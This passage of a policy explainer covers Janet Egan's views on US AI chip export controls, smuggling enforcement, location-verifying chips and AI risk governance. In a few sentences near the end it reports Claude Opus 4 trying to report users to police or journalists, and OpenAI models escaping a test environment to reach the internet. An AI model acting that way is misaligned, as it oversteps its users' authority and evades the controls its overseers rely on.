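BIS (2026) defends the rule on grounds of consistency, arguing that remote access should not defeat restrictions on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing a gap that China had used for years. The consistency argument is a good one, because if 10,000 chips are too dangerous for a Chinese company to buy in Malaysia, they are not much safer when another company there owns them and the Chinese company runs them all day.

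The main argument against the rule is that American companies will lose business while China builds up its own capacity, as Heim and Egan argued in 2023. BIS has gone further than they recommended by covering all large Chinese customers, not just those on the Entity List. The rule still stops short of the blanket ban they opposed, since small rentals don't need a licence and BIS can approve large ones. How much it differs from a ban in practice depends on how many licences BIS grants.

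Egan appears to have made no public comment on the rule, and her 2023 position is a poor guide to what she would say. She and Heim argued for restraint then because they thought models had not yet shown serious national security risks, and they expected the restrictions to widen once models did.

Lawyers have raised narrower complaints. BIS issued the rule without the usual prior notice and comment, though it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster call some of its claims about the legality of earlier data centre deals contestable, and operators who had read the 2009 and 2014 opinions could fairly say they had relied on them. The rule's authorship is also odd, because BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

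Congress may give BIS firmer legal authority. According to the summary on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* page, the bill would extend export controls to remote access, which it defines as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection. The change could matter most for chips inside the United States. The November rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia. Under the Act, BIS could require a licence for that rental as well.

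The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill in the Senate in December 2025. The House bill is still in the Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page.

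## What does she want done about chip exports, smuggling, China and the security of frontier AI?

Egan wants the United States to supply more computing power to other countries if they keep it secure and out of Chinese hands. She also wants it to keep the largest AI clusters at home and in a few closely allied countries, and to spend more on catching smugglers. She set out this position in July 2025, two months after the Trump administration dropped a rule that would have rationed AI chips to most of the world.

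### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Britain and Japan could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. All other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, fell into a middle tier, where a company could buy up to 1,700 of the most advanced chips without a licence. Larger orders counted towards a national cap of about 50,000 chips through 2027, unless the buyer earned a higher allocation by meeting security standards and cutting its technological ties with China.

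American cloud companies could build data centres abroad if they met the security standards and kept most of their AI compute in the United States. The rule also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and no model had yet been trained with that much compute.

On *Lawfare Daily* that week, Egan called the middle tier the "real game changer", because earlier controls had singled out particular countries, while this rule sorted every country into tiers. She liked that BIS had published its reasons and criteria, since governments usually make national security decisions in secret. She also expected the rule to increase trade in the short term, because the 1,700-chip allowance would spare many buyers a licence application.

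Heim, her fellow guest, thought little would change for most countries, because hardly anyone outside the United States planned a cluster of 100,000 chips. Egan replied that "the perception matters", because the US government was publicly telling other governments that it would decide the future of AI. She had some sympathy with critics who thought this would damage trust in American technology. She also worried about enforcement. BIS was already short of money, and she saw no sense in expanding its job so much without new staff, processes or technology.

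In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. By July Egan thought the rule's goals were sound but its approach was too restrictive and unilateral.

### Why sell computing power abroad?

Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that whoever supplies a country's data centres gains lasting influence there. Switching AI models is fairly easy, but replacing data centres and specialised chips is expensive and disruptive. Chinese companies cannot yet supply many advanced chips. If American companies meet the demand first, Egan expects much of the market to be closed to Chinese companies by the time they are ready to export.

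She cites Huawei as a precedent. The Chinese telecoms company sold 5G equipment around the world before the United States and its allies recognised the security risk, and it still supplies 30 per cent of the world's telecoms equipment. Congress authorised another $3 billion in late 2024 to help remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and BT expected to spend about $646 million removing it in Britain.

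Egan fears that Chinese AI infrastructure would expose the countries that host it to spying and political pressure. After Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China banned imports of Australian rock lobster. The industry had been sending more than 90 per cent of its exports to China.

The Huawei case is good evidence that installed hardware is expensive to remove, but weaker evidence of permanent influence, because data centres replace their AI chips every few years and could switch supplier each time. The buildings, power supply and software would still give the first supplier an advantage.

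The United States currently has the stronger position. Egan cites estimates that Nvidia holds about 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chips, and that four American companies hold 66 per cent of the cloud market. The main American weakness is electricity. New data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection, and recent American nuclear reactors took an average of ten years and five months to build, compared with six years and seven months in China. The American average covers only two reactors, both at one plant in Georgia, but the wait for grid connections alone would push some construction abroad.

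Egan therefore wants Washington to choose where the construction goes, and she names six priority partners. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy to rival American capacity. India and Brazil are large emerging economies that China could draw closer to itself. Only Australia and the United Kingdom, which already share nuclear submarine technology with the United States under the AUKUS pact, would host frontier AI. Australia could offer a remote, guarded site modelled on Pine Gap, the secret US-Australian base in its outback.

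The other four would get "subfrontier" compute. Egan would also offer them American investment and help with uses such as drug discovery and farming. She would subsidise access to American AI for universities and public bodies in partner countries. She hopes that countries with useful AI services will feel less need to build their own frontier clusters.

### Would the exported chips leak?

Sending more chips abroad gives smugglers more to steal and Chinese companies more to rent, which export controls are meant to prevent. Egan's own account of the Gulf illustrates this risk. Under a deal announced in May 2025, the Emirates could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Emirati AI company. G42 had earlier agreed to give up its Chinese investments, but they reportedly went to a fund controlled by the sheikh who chairs G42. If even 1 per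 cent of a year's chips were diverted to China, it would gain 5,000.

Egan would attach conditions to chip exports. Data centres in the Emirates would need strong cyber and physical security, robust KYC checks on cloud customers, and safeguards against diverting chips to China. She would start from the security requirements in the Diffusion Rule. In Brazil, she would also stop Chinese customers from renting frontier-scale compute remotely. In poorer countries, she favours joint ventures, like the data centre G42 and Microsoft are building in Kenya, because American part-owners could maintain the safeguards.

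Some critics expect partners to turn to China if Washington asks for too much. Egan thinks this is unlikely in the near term because Chinese suppliers cannot meet demand even at home. That is a good answer while the shortage lasts, and she wants the government to review its conditions as Chinese supply improves.

Many foreign governments also worry about American surveillance. Egan recommends confidential computing for them, though providers would then find it harder to notice that an approved customer was working for someone else.

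Her line between frontier and subfrontier compute is less convincing, because she puts no number on it. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would draw five gigawatts, and she cites a forecast that training a leading model will need that much by 2030. On those figures, the Emirates could eventually host a frontier training run. Where to draw the line was still unsettled a year later, when Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) set out to define which AI assets and workloads could go to which countries, and under what conditions.

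### Tracing smuggled chips

Egan cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. It comes from a CNAS paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the true figure is very uncertain. Journalists had traced three shipments worth $103 million, $120 million and $230 million, while BIS had $57 million for export enforcement in the 2024 financial year.

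She wants BIS to hire more export control specialists and work more closely with the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea, whose companies supply the chip industry with products that China cannot easily replace. She also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund chips that can prove where they are. She offers no design for these chips and relies on her colleagues' technical research. Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri wrote a CNAS working paper on technology to secure the chip supply chain.

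In one common design, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. If a smuggler moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, a server in Singapore would not get a reply for at least 17 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

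A smuggler could keep the chip offline, but that would give inspectors a reason to visit the buyer. Extracting the chip's secret key would be a more serious attack. Egan says the location-checking technology needs more development and testing before companies build it into commercial chips. Even perfect location checks would not show who was using a chip. If a Chinese company rented chips that had never left Singapore, the chips would still pass, so location checks cannot replace KYC.

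Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow checks by inspection, company declaration or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but put nothing in writing.

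The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In November the Senate was considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows sales of the older H200 case by case.

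### What did the Nvidia hearing establish?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee the same day that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, senators asked him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence.

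Huang's admission is credible because Nvidia had good reason to avoid making it, but it does not establish how many chips reached China, what part Megaspeed played or whether Nvidia broke the law. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. Congress is still investigating, and the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

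In a response for CNAS, Emily Kilcrease and Chilukuri called the scandal a wake-up call for Congress. Egan does not appear to have commented. The admission supports her demand for better enforcement, but it also strengthens the case against exporting more chips before enforcement improves.

### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Egan accepts the objection that broad controls give money and experience to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, because Chinese developers that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from them. She and Heim made this argument in 2023 against a ban on cloud access, and in 2025 she warned that controls on neutral countries could lead those countries to invest in alternatives to American technology.

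On *Lawfare Daily*, Egan argued that Beijing was already doing everything it could to catch up, so the Diffusion Rule would make little difference to its efforts. She later cited a Chinese state chip fund of nearly $100 billion, but added that China had not shown it could make competitive AI chips at scale. Huawei had illegally obtained more than 2.9 million advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a shell company.

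This is only a partial answer. The Chinese government would probably have spent the money anyway, but many Chinese companies would have kept buying Nvidia's chips if they could, and their orders now help Huawei. Egan has better evidence that the controls hurt China. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said its problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Parrack's estimate of the American lead in AI compute also suggests that China was still far behind in 2026. Egan expects that lead to be temporary, so she wants American companies to win foreign markets now.

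### Protecting model weights

On *Lawfare Daily*, Egan said the security requirements were a big part of the Diffusion Rule because they would protect valuable intellectual property in data centres abroad. Heim said that thieves usually steal data over the network, and that export rules do not cover data centres inside the United States, where companies train most of the leading models.

Egan's own recommendations are mostly about where frontier models should be located and which standards data centres should meet. She would limit frontier training to the United States and its closest allies, and promote common security standards through the G7 and technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which she wrote with Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers, recommends funding ten information security specialists at the Center for AI Standards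 and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Neither report sets a security standard for American AI labs, so the gap Heim identified remains.

Better security for a model's weights would not stop distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Egan notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's o1 in this way or through informal conversations. Preventing distillation requires limits on how customers use a model.

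### Managing risk to stay ahead

Egan and colleagues argue that the United States will lose its lead in AI if it manages the risks badly. Their main example is nuclear power. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 killed nobody, but the country approved no new reactors for more than 30 years afterward. They fear that a serious AI accident would provoke a similar backlash. The comparison somewhat overstates the accident's effect, because orders for American reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

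Their second argument is that a foreign government running its services on a closed American model has to trust the company behind it and the rules that company follows. The early commercial aviation industry asked for federal regulation because safety standards would persuade people to fly. Egan and her co-authors also warn against heavy regulation, and partly blame the European Union's weakness in AI on its rules.

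They warn of automated cyberattacks, help for people trying to make biological weapons, and AI systems that malfunction or escape human control. In one 2025 test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists. That year, Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign toxins such as ricin so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed them.

Companies share information about such dangers voluntarily, and doing so can hurt them. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists, although other companies' models later showed similar behaviour in tests. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

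Egan and colleagues would make CAISI the lead agency on AI risk and give it $59.2 million a year, enough for 100 staff. It received between $10 million and $20 million in the 2025 financial year, while Britain's equivalent was due to get $88 million for 2026. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers, a national security working group that prepares responses in advance and reports to Congress, and regular exercises with AI companies. They would create a review board to investigate serious AI incidents, with the power to demand evidence.

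Compulsory testing and information sharing would come only if the voluntary system failed. But a government relying on voluntary reports may not learn what companies have left out. Whistleblowers would help only if an employee noticed the danger and was willing to speak up.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised internet access. In response, Egan and Ruby Scanlon argued in a CNAS article that Washington must not ignore this "warning shot".

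### Talking to China about accidents

Egan wants to keep advanced chips from China but cooperate with it on some AI risks. In July 2025 she wrote that global AI standards should eventually include China, because unsafe development there could harm Americans. Egan and colleagues later proposed a "Track 1.5" dialogue, in which American and Chinese officials would discuss how to respond to AI incidents with academics and people from industry.

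They base the proposal on the convention on assistance after nuclear accidents, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The United States would protect its intelligence and strategic interests in the talks. Sharing methods for containing an accident need not involve chips or model weights, so the proposal is compatible with the export controls she supports. Getting either government to report an accident promptly would be harder if the report revealed what its most advanced models could do.
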